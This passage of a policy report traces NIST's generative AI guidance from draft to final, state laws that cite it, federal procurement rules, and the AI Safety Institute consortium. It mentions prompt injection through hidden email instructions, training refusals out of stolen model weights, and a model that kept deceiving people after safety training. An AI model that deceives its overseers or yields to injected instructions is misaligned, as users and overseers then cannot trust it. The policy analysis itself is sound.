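| Manage | 74 | 43 | 42% |
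| Total | 466 | 212 | 55% |
| Security subcategory (within Measure) | 25 | 9 | 64% |

Much of the shortening was tidying up. At least eight of the draft's Govern actions dealt with rules on acceptable use, and the final has three. Seven draft actions recommended or mentioned blockchain, mostly as a way of tracking content, and the final tables do not mention it. Few organisations could have worked through 466 entries, so a shorter list probably had a better chance of being read.

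Some of the cuts removed substance. The draft's security actions included tracking who had access to training data and checking vendors' documentation of their security controls. NIST dropped both, although the first is a fairly direct defence against data poisoning. It also softened several passages and strengthened at least one.

| Subject | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum set of tasks | 33 of 49 subcategories marked "foundational" | No such marks |
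| Outside checks | "Independent audits or assessments" | "Independent evaluations or assessments", in proportion to the risk |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Disclose it | "Consider disclosing" it in relevant contexts |
| Records | Keep a full history for the long term | Keep a history |
| Copyrighted training data | Verify its removal | Take reasonable measures to review it, and remove it "where appropriate" |
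| Stopping a system | Verify that it can be paused or terminated quickly | Ensure that it can be deactivated, and have a plan to halt development if the risk is unacceptable |

NIST weakened the profile most by dropping the "foundational" marks, which identified the actions organisations should treat as a minimum. A law or contract could have referred to those marks. The loss mattered less for security, because NIST had not marked Measure 2.7 as foundational even in April.

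The word "audit" almost disappeared. Audit clauses in supplier contracts became clauses that let the customer "evaluate" the supplier's processes, regular audits of AI systems became regular monitoring, and security audits became security checks. In an audit, someone independent usually compares a company's conduct with a fixed standard and reports the result, whereas a company can monitor itself.

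Other changes went the opposite way. The final text adds protection for whistleblowers and calls for companies to plan tests for weapons and hacking capabilities before they develop a highly capable model. Its main security action now lists autonomous agents, model theft and the exposure of weights, none of which were in the April version of that action. The wording of the red-teaming action from the inbox example did not change.

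### Whose requests match the changes

NIST published the comments on the draft and the names of those who sent them. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented, as did the American Bankers Association, three music industry bodies, and METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The trade associations' requests are the easiest to compare with the final text because they are short lists of what their members wanted.

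BSA, the software association from the SBOM story, did well again. BSA (2024) made six requests about the profile, and four have a plausible counterpart in the final version. It wanted NIST to revise the recommendations on independent audits, and NIST changed the audits to evaluations. It objected that keeping documentation for a long time raises privacy issues, and NIST removed the words "long term" but did not add the privacy point to that action. It wanted companies to have full legal use of data for training, including copyrighted data, and NIST replaced the action on verifying that copyrighted material had been removed with the softer one. It also asked for a different trigger for impact assessments. The draft called for them before a company deployed any update, and the final version does not.

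There is less evidence that BSA's other two requests changed the text. BSA wanted practices to fit each organisation's role in the AI supply chain, but the draft already warned that some actions suit developers and not the companies that use their models. BSA also wanted red-teaming advice for specific circumstances, but the appendix on red-teaming changed little.

The change that most closely matches a comment is to the definition of generative AI. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, questioned whether the executive order's term "dual-use foundation model" should cover every foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model on which others build. NIST's draft said generative AI generally meant "dual-use" foundation models, but the final version defines it as foundation models and makes the dual-use kind a subcategory.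 SIIA also asked for flexibility on auditing, as BSA did, and for foundational actions that took account of an organisation's risks and the capacity of small businesses. NIST went further than this last request and abolished the category of foundational actions.

Civil society groups had mixed results. Jessica Newman, director of the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, welcomed the addition of threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. But she told Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, that NIST had ignored a proposal from numerous groups to add a risk category for jobs and the workplace. The privacy organisation EPIC (2024) asked for more transparency, but the wording on telling users about AI became weaker.

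EPIC also wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general risks in the AI RMF. The final version links each of the twelve risks to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, but EPIC's request may not have been the reason. The draft had already promised tags for those characteristics, so NIST may have finished what it had planned. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, had also asked for closer alignment with the framework (PSC 2024).

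The largest change, the halving of the list of actions, has the same problem. NIST itself had asked in the draft whether it could combine or condense some of them. Companies had told the agency in the earlier round, according to Axios, not to make the rules too strict or prescriptive, so they had reason to welcome a shorter list. Overworked staff with eight weeks left would also have wanted one. The halving is therefore poor evidence of vendor influence. The change from "audit" to "evaluation" is better evidence because it occurs in several places and nothing in NIST's own questions called for it.

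The additions on dangerous capabilities are just as hard to trace. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, criticised the draft as complacent about weapons risks and proposed extra Govern actions. The final version has new actions of that kind under Govern. However, it kept the reassuring passage about research in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine, and dropped the draft's example of a model that kept deceiving people after safety training. Even if safety organisations' comments led to the new actions, they did not persuade NIST that the draft understated the risks.

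The comments are public, but the final text rarely links a change to a comment. In one footnote, NIST credits "some commenters" with the point that calling an AI's errors "hallucinations" makes the AI sound human, though NIST had made that point itself in April.

Comparing drafts also misses whatever happened before the first one. In its reply to the earlier request for information, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) pointed NIST to its own paper on authenticating AI-generated content. The April draft links to that paper in its passage on techniques for tracking provenance. ITI's reply may not have led to the link, since the paper was already public and NIST staff or a member of the working group could have found it. But the draft already cited an industry paper, on one of the four subjects to which NIST had limited the group, before outsiders could comment on it.

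## 2023–2026: Laws, buyers and banks that took up the NIST documents

Since 2024, two state legislatures have attached legal consequences to the AI RMF or the Generative AI Profile, and the financial industry has adapted the framework for its members, all without NIST having to revise either document. Federal buyers have mostly turned to other documents.

### Texas: protection for companies that catch themselves

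On 22 June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main prohibitions on companies depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system that intentionally aims to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes, or do so with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, so someone harmed by a system has to complain to that office.

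The Generative AI Profile comes up in the part on penalties. A defendant "may not be found liable if" it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" any of these routes:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- "an internal review process", if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version of" the Generative AI Profile "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems".

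The words "most recent version" give NIST some influence over Texas law, because a revision of the profile would change what a Texas company has to show. This could matter, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF. The words "substantially complies" cause more difficulty, as the act does not define them and the profile lists 212 actions without setting a threshold for compliance.

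A fictional recruitment firm in Dallas, Juniper Staffing, uses a language model to rank job applications. A manager adds an instruction to put applicants over 50 last. Age is a protected characteristic under the act, and the manager meant to discriminate. Three months later, Juniper's compliance team finds and deletes the instruction during its quarterly review of every AI tool's instructions. By then a rejected applicant has complained through the attorney general's website.

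The attorney general can demand a high-level description of the system's purpose, data, performance measures and safeguards. If he concludes that Juniper broke the law, he must notify the firm and wait 60 days. Juniper can end the matter within those 60 days by correcting the violation, documenting how it did so and changing its policies to prevent another. Most firms would do this and so would never need the profile.

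The defence matters if the attorney general sues anyway, for instance because applicants have already lost jobs and he considers the violation incurable. The penalty for an incurable violation is between $80,000 and $200,000. To use the defence, Juniper would produce its records: the name of the person responsible for the tool, its list of risks, the results of tests before launch and the schedule for the quarterly reviews. The attorney general might reply that the firm had carried out only 60 of the 212 actions. The court would have to decide whether 60 was substantial, with little help from either the act or the profile.

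If a tester had found the instruction, Juniper would have had the same protection without using the profile. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework, unless the state shows otherwise. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably advise Juniper to test its tools often, keep the results, and treat the profile as a backup.

The defence also has little to do with security. A company that lets a thief copy its model does not break any of the prohibitions described above. The act deals with the security of AI systems only in an amendment to the state's privacy law, which requires companies that process personal data on behalf of others to help secure the data that an AI system collects, stores and processes. The amendment does not mention NIST. A firm that wants the defence still has some reason to carry out the profile's security actions,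 since they would count towards substantial compliance.

In a statement attached to the signed bill, Abbott wrote that federal law might end up prohibiting states from enforcing rules on AI. If so, state agencies were to act to protect Texas's federal funding.

### Colorado: a stronger link that never took effect

Colorado's AI act, signed in May 2024, gave the NIST framework a larger role than Texas did. The act required reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Companies using AI for these decisions could show reasonable care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

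The act also gave a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation through feedback, red-teaming or internal review, provided the company complied with the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, or a recognised equivalent. In Texas a framework matters only to a company that relies on internal review, whereas in Colorado it would have mattered however the company found the problem.

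Suppose Juniper opens an office in Denver. Nobody there tells the model to discriminate, but it has learned from the firm's past hiring decisions to rank women lower. In Texas this would probably not violate the AI act, under which a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. Colorado's law was meant to prevent this kind of discrimination. Juniper would have defended itself there with its programme: who was responsible for the tool, how the firm had identified the risk of bias, how often it compared results for men and women, and what it did about a gap. The two sides would then have argued over whether the firm had taken reasonable care, in terms taken mostly from the NIST framework.

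No company had to make that argument. The legislature postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act in federal court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and the court stayed enforcement in April, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). The state's attorney general also promised not to enforce the act while its replacement was pending.

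Governor Jared Polis convened a working group in October 2025, the group released a proposed replacement for the act in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted the text nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, LawFuel reported, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

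The new law gives consumers notice and other rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. The NIST framework lost its place in the law because it would have helped companies prove reasonable care, which they no longer had to do.

Vendors had reason to welcome this. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado because of the act. They objected to its costs and duties, however, and the framework was the part of the act that gave companies some certainty about how to comply. The rewrite followed several years of negotiation between the industry and consumer advocates, so the large majorities that passed it probably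 reflect compromise and not only successful lobbying.

### California and New York: standards that a company chooses for itself

Two states' laws on the most powerful AI models have much looser links to standards. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

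A NIST document can count as any of these, depending on how one reads the phrase, but the law does not name a NIST document or require developers to adopt one. Developers must describe an approach. A developer that wrote that it had studied the AI RMF and found its own methods more suitable would arguably comply.

SB 53 can still make a voluntary standard binding indirectly. Developers must comply with their own published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promises in its framework to test every model against a particular NIST guideline, that guideline becomes binding on that company alone. This rewards vague drafting, so a company's lawyers will prefer "informed by" to "in accordance with", because the state can check whether the company followed a guideline but can do very little to enforce a promise to be informed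 by one.

California's law is more specific about security than Texas's. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but the developer decides the level of protection.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar gap. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in their models and in industry best practices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it closer to California's. Developers could review their protocols against best practices without following them, and neither approach makes any particular document compulsory.

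### Federal buyers mostly use other texts

Federal contracts mostly don't require the AI RMF, although the US government buys a great deal of AI and employs the people who wrote the framework. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, replaced the Biden administration's two memoranda on AI with M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum on use, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep people in charge of it and give those affected a way to appeal. Much of this resembles the AI RMF, though the list does not refer to it. Unlike the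 AI RMF, the practices are binding on agencies. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025. Several of the terms it requires concern security or make security easier to check:

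- The vendor may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent.
- The agency must be able to test the system regularly, and when it runs its own evaluations the vendor should not have access to the test data.
- The contract may not prevent an agency from sharing the test results internally.
- An AI system that runs as a government information system needs an official authorisation before it goes into use.

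None of the contract terms that the memorandum requires mentions the AI RMF or the profile. The authorisation does bring in other NIST documents, because federal law and OMB's own rules require agencies to protect their information systems with NIST's general security standards, including controls from its catalogue, SP 800-53. A vendor that runs a chatbot for an agency therefore has to meet those standards, but following NIST's guidance on chatbots is optional.

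The memorandum also does not cover common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as word processors that suggest wording. This gap matters for prompt injection. The inbox assistant from the first section would probably be covered if it were sold separately, but it might well be exempt as a minor feature of a popular email program, even though an attacker could trick it in the same way.

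### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, has gone further by drafting its own standard clause. The clause stems partly from the April 2025 memorandum and partly from OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require that the language models they buy be politically neutral. GSA published a first draft for comment in March 2026 and a second in June.

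The clause takes effect as a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that avoids the formal rulemaking process. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause has applied since 19 October 2026 and that contracting officers could use it earlier. The second draft received more than 75 comments.

| Issue | Earlier draft | Final clause |
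|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors | Duties depend on the subcontractor's role | Duties apply only to those that handle government data |
| Vetting suppliers | "Due diligence" over a model's developers, operators, integrators and service providers | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
| Neutrality | No built-in "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
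| Suspending the model | Until the vendor has dealt with performance problems | At any time |

Vendors gained most on subcontractors. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on and publishes models, had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final rule on subcontractors matches this. A company that trains a model but never sees government data is now exempt from many of the duties. This makes sense for protecting the government's data, but less sense for poisoned training data, since the damage happens before any agency becomes a customer.

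Not all of the changes favoured industry. The government strengthened its power to suspend a model and kept the right to run automated tests for safety and other properties. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. The wording on vetting is stronger than before but covers fewer companies. The title also became narrower, changing from GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), to a version about safeguarding data within language models, which *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) responds to. Those comments come from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government.

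According to Will, GSA does not expect to post a line-by-line account of the changes. As with NIST's profile, outsiders can compare the drafts with the comments but will have to guess at the agency's reasons.

### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

Congress came closest to making AI security guidance compulsory in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 orders the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then require contractors to follow that framework. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) lists the framework's subjects, including insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The framework covers technology such as model weights, training data and source code. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to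 that of national security systems.

The framework must draw on existing cybersecurity documents, including NIST's Special Publication 800 series, "to the maximum extent feasible". Neither the AI RMF nor the Generative AI Profile belongs to that series, and NIST numbers them separately. The department may use them, but Congress pointed it to the older security texts. NIST's newer work on security controls for AI, which builds on SP 800-53, therefore has a better chance than the profile of influencing defence contracts.

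The section also says the department must seek to collaborate with industry and academia through a new or existing public-private partnership, which would be similar to a working group. Vendors can point out in those meetings that Congress ordered the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Lobbying for stronger security had some effect too. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the act's procurement requirements for AI security among the provisions the group pressed for.

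Congress wanted the framework to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. CMMC's second level consists of the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171, and a contractor that doesn't meet them risks losing defence work. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the scheme began with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and that the department finalised it only in the autumn of 2025.

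On 13 July 2026 the department suspended CMMC's second phase, due to start on 10 November, and began a review meant to reduce the burden of compliance, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, that the department expects contractors' feedback to shape the reforms. The AI framework depends on CMMC, whose rules are now under revision.

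Section 1513 sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for an update to Congress but none for finishing the framework. After that date, the consultancy Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC* still described the Section 1513 framework as under development. The framework has not stalled by the test in the first section, but only because it has no completion deadline.

### Banks write a longer list for themselves

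The financial sector has done the most with the AI RMF. The US Treasury backed the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between a committee of financial regulators and a council of financial companies. The group brought together senior executives, federal and state regulators and others, and finished its work by February 2026. The Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* announced six resources to be released during that month, including a glossary and, most importantly, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework.

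The financial version keeps the NIST framework's four functions and adds 230 control objectives, more than three for each NIST subcategory, which state in more detail what a bank's controls should achieve. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a questionnaire helps an institution work out how far it has gone in adopting AI, and that the objectives are sorted by stage of adoption. A small bank that has just bought its first customer-service chatbot can therefore start with fewer objectives than a large bank that already uses AI to approve loans.

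The Treasury released the framework, but the industry led the writing. The partnership calls the framework "industry-led", according to the law firm Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, which also mentions more than 100 financial institutions and input from NIST. The technology company Persistent's *The AI Governance Debt* puts the number of institutions at 108. The Cyber Risk Institute, which develops security guidance for the financial sector, took part, and some accounts name the framework after it. The framework's references include the Generative AI Profile, the EU's AI Act and American supervisory guidance on model risk, according to the consultancy KPMG.

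Trade associations had wanted NIST's profile to be flexible, but a detailed list that regulators helped to prepare is probably more useful to a bank than a short one that leaves everybody guessing. Examiners, the regulators' inspectors, visit banks regularly and ask how they control their risks. A software company with no examiner has less to gain from the detail. Sorting the objectives by stage also gives banks some flexibility.

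The Treasury did not instruct examiners to use the list in either of its two announcements. It described the group's resources as "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* connects the glossary, not the framework, with more consistent supervision. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects many of the objectives to produce evidence that can withstand audits and supervisory review, and notes that state regulators look to such guidance for emerging best practice. This is a reasonable prediction from a firm that advises companies on compliance, but it isn't evidence that an examiner has marked a bank down for ignoring the framework.

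As a document, the framework compares well with the others in this section. The group finished it, the main participants were the organisations that would have to apply it, and it gave smaller banks a place to start. However, it has the weakest legal force in the first section's table, because a bank that ignores it faces no direct penalty.

### Claimed and demonstrated use

A reference in a law or a contract gives companies a reason to use a document, but does not establish that they do. Surveys provide limited evidence of use, because the NIST AI Risk Management Framework has no certificate and no minimum requirement. A company that had only borrowed the framework's four functions as headings for a slide could truthfully say it uses the framework, as could one that worked through all 72 subcategories before every launch.

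The difference is easier to see in defence contracting, which has a fixed list to check against. During CMMC's first phase, contractors assess themselves against the 110 requirements and submit a score. A false score can expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so they have some reason to be accurate. The suspended second phase would have expanded assessments by outsiders, who can find errors that a contractor has missed or chosen to overlook. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that self-assessments continue during the review. The department will therefore still collect scores, but with fewer independent checks than planned.

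AI makes those claims less reliable, even when they are honest. According to Elevate, the most common AI-related finding in assessments is undocumented use, where employees use AI services for work with sensitive information without the organisation's knowledge. Elevate sells help with this problem and gives no figure, but it is easy to see how this could happen. A contractor might have a careful programme based on the AI RMF for the three AI systems it has approved. If an engineer pastes a restricted drawing into a free chatbot on a personal account, the programme does not cover the system that leaked the drawing. A survey would still record the contractor as a user of the framework.

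Much of the other evidence also comes from the companies themselves. The Texas attorney general can demand descriptions of a firm's safeguards, and the financial framework starts with a questionnaire that a bank fills in about itself. OMB's purchasing memorandum provides for a harder test, in which an agency tries the vendor's product on data the vendor hasn't seen. Such a test can show whether an assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email, but not whether the vendor has read anything by NIST, and an agency that gets a good result has little reason to ask.

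## 2023–2026: The consortium of the US AI Safety Institute

While lawmakers and banks were taking up NIST's existing documents, the agency assembled a more formal group to help write new ones. It called for members of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023, the day after the US government announced a new AI Safety Institute, led by NIST, at a summit in Britain. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium in February 2024, and its members first met in person that December. Little more became public about the group until May 2026, when NIST renamed it and changed its purpose.

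### Membership by contract

Unlike NIST's earlier open group on generative AI, which took anyone who filled in a form, the consortium took only organisations that sent a letter of interest. In its formal call, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked applicants what role they would play, what expertise they would bring and which products, services or data they would use.

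Successful applicants then signed a CRADA, a contract with the same terms for every member. Under the federal statute that allows these agreements, an agency may contribute staff, equipment and premises but may not pay its partners. Organisations that could not legally sign a CRADA could join under a separate agreement if NIST consented.

A member that wants a new engineer to join even a single discussion must ask NIST to amend its contract. According to answers NIST published for members in July 2026, the engineer cannot take part until the agency returns the completed amendment. A large company has lawyers who do this routinely, but a small charity may decide that one discussion isn't worth the paperwork.

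NIST set a deadline of 2 December 2023 for letters and later extended it to 15 January 2024. It received more than 600, according to the consortium's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. Membership passed 200 by 8 February 2024 and 290 by December, though later NIST pages give "more than 280". By any of these counts, fewer than half of the letters led to membership.

### What members offered, and who was missing

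NIST collected members' statements on joining in NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*. Most express general support, but a few are more specific:

- Adobe hoped to work on guidance for authenticating digital content. It offered what it had learned from helping to lead an industry initiative on the subject and an open standard, C2PA, for recording where a file came from.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, offered expertise in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models.
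- Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up, offered its technology for testing and monitoring AI systems.
- Civic Hacker, a software company, was the most concrete. It said it was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos.

The model testers METR and Apollo Research also joined, as did the software association BSA. Some members used their statements partly as advertising, such as Backpack Healthcare, which introduced itself as the only pediatric mental health company in the consortium. This may be one reason NIST later limited members to a fixed public statement, which includes a disclaimer that the agency endorses no product.

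The statements date from around the launch, so they mostly describe intentions. NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency has not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Civic Hacker's memos or Adobe's experience influenced anything.

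The consortium included the largest vendors, with MeriTalk listing Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members. It did not include people without an organisation, such as any independent researcher who had found a new way to attack chatbots, or organisations that missed the January 2024 deadline. NIST took no new applications until May 2026, so a security start-up founded in the spring of 2024 had to wait about two years to apply.

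### Five work areas

At a workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed four groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. None had security as its main subject. By the end of 2024 there were five areas, and one of them did. The inbox assistant from the first section shows what each might involve:

- **Generative AI risk management**: the company decides whether the assistant is safe enough to launch and records why.
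- **Synthetic content**: it looks for ways to detect or label material made by AI, such as a forged voice message from its chief executive.
- **Evaluations**: it measures what the underlying model can do, including things it should not help with, such as writing working malware.
- **Red-teaming**: testers attack the assistant, for instance by hiding instructions in emails.
- **Model safety and security**: the model's developer protects it from theft and builds safeguards against misuse.

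NIST listed nine tasks in its call, and the table compares the main ones with what appeared. The third column comes from *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, NIST's account of the meeting at the University of Maryland on 7 December 2024. NIST did not assign the presentations to work areas, so their placement in the table is approximate.

| Area | Promised in 2023 | Presented by members, December 2024 | Written by NIST or the institute |
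|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk | Guidelines, tools and best practices | Findings on a template for reporting use of the Generative AI Profile | The profile (final, July 2024) |
| Synthetic content | Guidance and tools for authenticating content | None mentioned | AI 100-4, a survey of techniques (final, November 2024) |
| Evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for harmful capabilities | Lessons on testing for chemical and biological misuse | AI 800-3 on statistics and AI 800-4 on monitoring after release (2026); SP 2400-801 on uplift (draft, November 2026) |
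| Red-teaming | Guidance, methods and skills | None mentioned | Parts of the profile and of AI 800-1 |
| Model safety and security | Secure development practices | Assessment of safeguards against misuse | SP 800-218A on secure development (final, July 2024); AI 800-1 on misuse (second draft, January 2025) |

Members may have helped with several documents in the last column, but NIST or the institute decided what went into them. The public can see the members' own work mainly through NIST's brief summaries of three presentations. NIST had promised testing environments and criteria for workforce skills, but its account of the meeting mentioned neither.

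The reporting template might have been the most useful thing the members produced. As the previous section explained, a company can say it uses NIST's AI documents after doing very little. With a shared form, buyers and researchers could have compared which of the profile's 212 actions each company had carried out and with what results, though companies would still have been reporting on themselves. None of the task groups NIST announced in 2026 has the template as its stated subject.

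### AI 800-1 and the misuse of powerful models

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), the institute's most ambitious draft, concerns models that could help someone attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The institute published one version in July 2024 and another in January 2025, and took comments on both.

The first draft set seven objectives. Suppose a fictional developer, Larch AI, is about to train a model that will write code much better than its last one.

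1. Larch anticipates misuse. It lists who might abuse the model, such as a gang that writes ransomware, and estimates how much the model could help.
2. It plans, by deciding how much of this risk it will accept and what it will do if the risk turns out higher.
3. It manages the risk of theft, before it has a model worth stealing.
4. It measures the risk, partly by having a red team try to get working ransomware out of the model.
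5. It checks before release that its safeguards are good enough.
6. It watches for misuse after release and responds to what it finds.
7. It publishes enough about all this for outsiders to judge its work.

Theft is more prominent here than in the Generative AI Profile, where it is one item among many, because the safeguards a developer puts on a released model don't stop someone who has stolen the weights. Larch can train its model to refuse requests for ransomware and can block customers who keep asking, but a thief can run the model privately and train the refusals away.

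As with the profile, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so Larch could set a high limit and still meet all seven objectives.

In the second draft, the institute added detail on hacking and on chemical and biological misuse. It also put more emphasis on the circumstances of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine or existing software. Both shifts in emphasis benefited companies that publish open models. But academics had already been arguing for marginal risk in print, so its greater prominence is weak evidence of vendor influence.

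The institute stopped taking comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 in March 2025. NIST's list of the institute's work, which it maintained to late November 2026, includes that draft but no final version. Legislatures and buyers rarely write unfinished drafts into laws or contracts, so AI 800-1 has been much less likely than the profile to gain legal force.

### A new agreement, and two new names for the institute

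The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed much of the consortium's original purpose. The institute then seemed likely to lose much of its staff, because most of them were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss, and Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was looking for savings across the government. By early March DOGE had spared the institute, thanks to resistance in Congress, general support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Musk's AI company, xAI, had meanwhile signed an agreement to work with the institute.

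Vendors thus helped to keep the institute open, but there is no sign that they wrote its new instructions. In March 2025 members learned of a revised agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, which reprints a WIRED story, reports that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". According to the trade magazine B&T, the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix models that treated people differently by gender, race, age or wealth.

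NIST also removed from the agreement the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling what AI had made. This removed most of the purpose of the synthetic content area, including the work Adobe had joined to do. Adobe was a large vendor with a ready-made standard and a commercial interest in the subject, but it could not keep that work in the agreement.

The reported deletions did not mention security, red-teaming or evaluations. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that those affected worried about political priorities influencing how scientists at NIST and their partners study AI. The damage to the security work was probably indirect, in that members had to wait to learn what the government still wanted from them.

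In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". In February Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own AI Safety Institute, as Fortune (2025) noted. The American name contains neither word, but the first task on the centre's list, reproduced by SSTI, an organisation that follows US science policy, was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. The centre was also to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

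The institute was renamed again after the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, National Security Agency and CISA, 2026) already lists it as a co-author under that name. The order covers websites, reports and policy documents but not statutory ones, and agencies still mix the old and new terms, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Tracing AI 800-1 from its first draft to the present therefore requires searching for the office under three names.

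CAISSI's mission has changed little since 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* says the centre's evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and represents the US abroad against regulation it considers burdensome. Much of its recent published work fits this description, including evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. It can do that work with its own staff or single partners, without a consortium of 280 organisations.

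### The relaunch of May 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. The change carried out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

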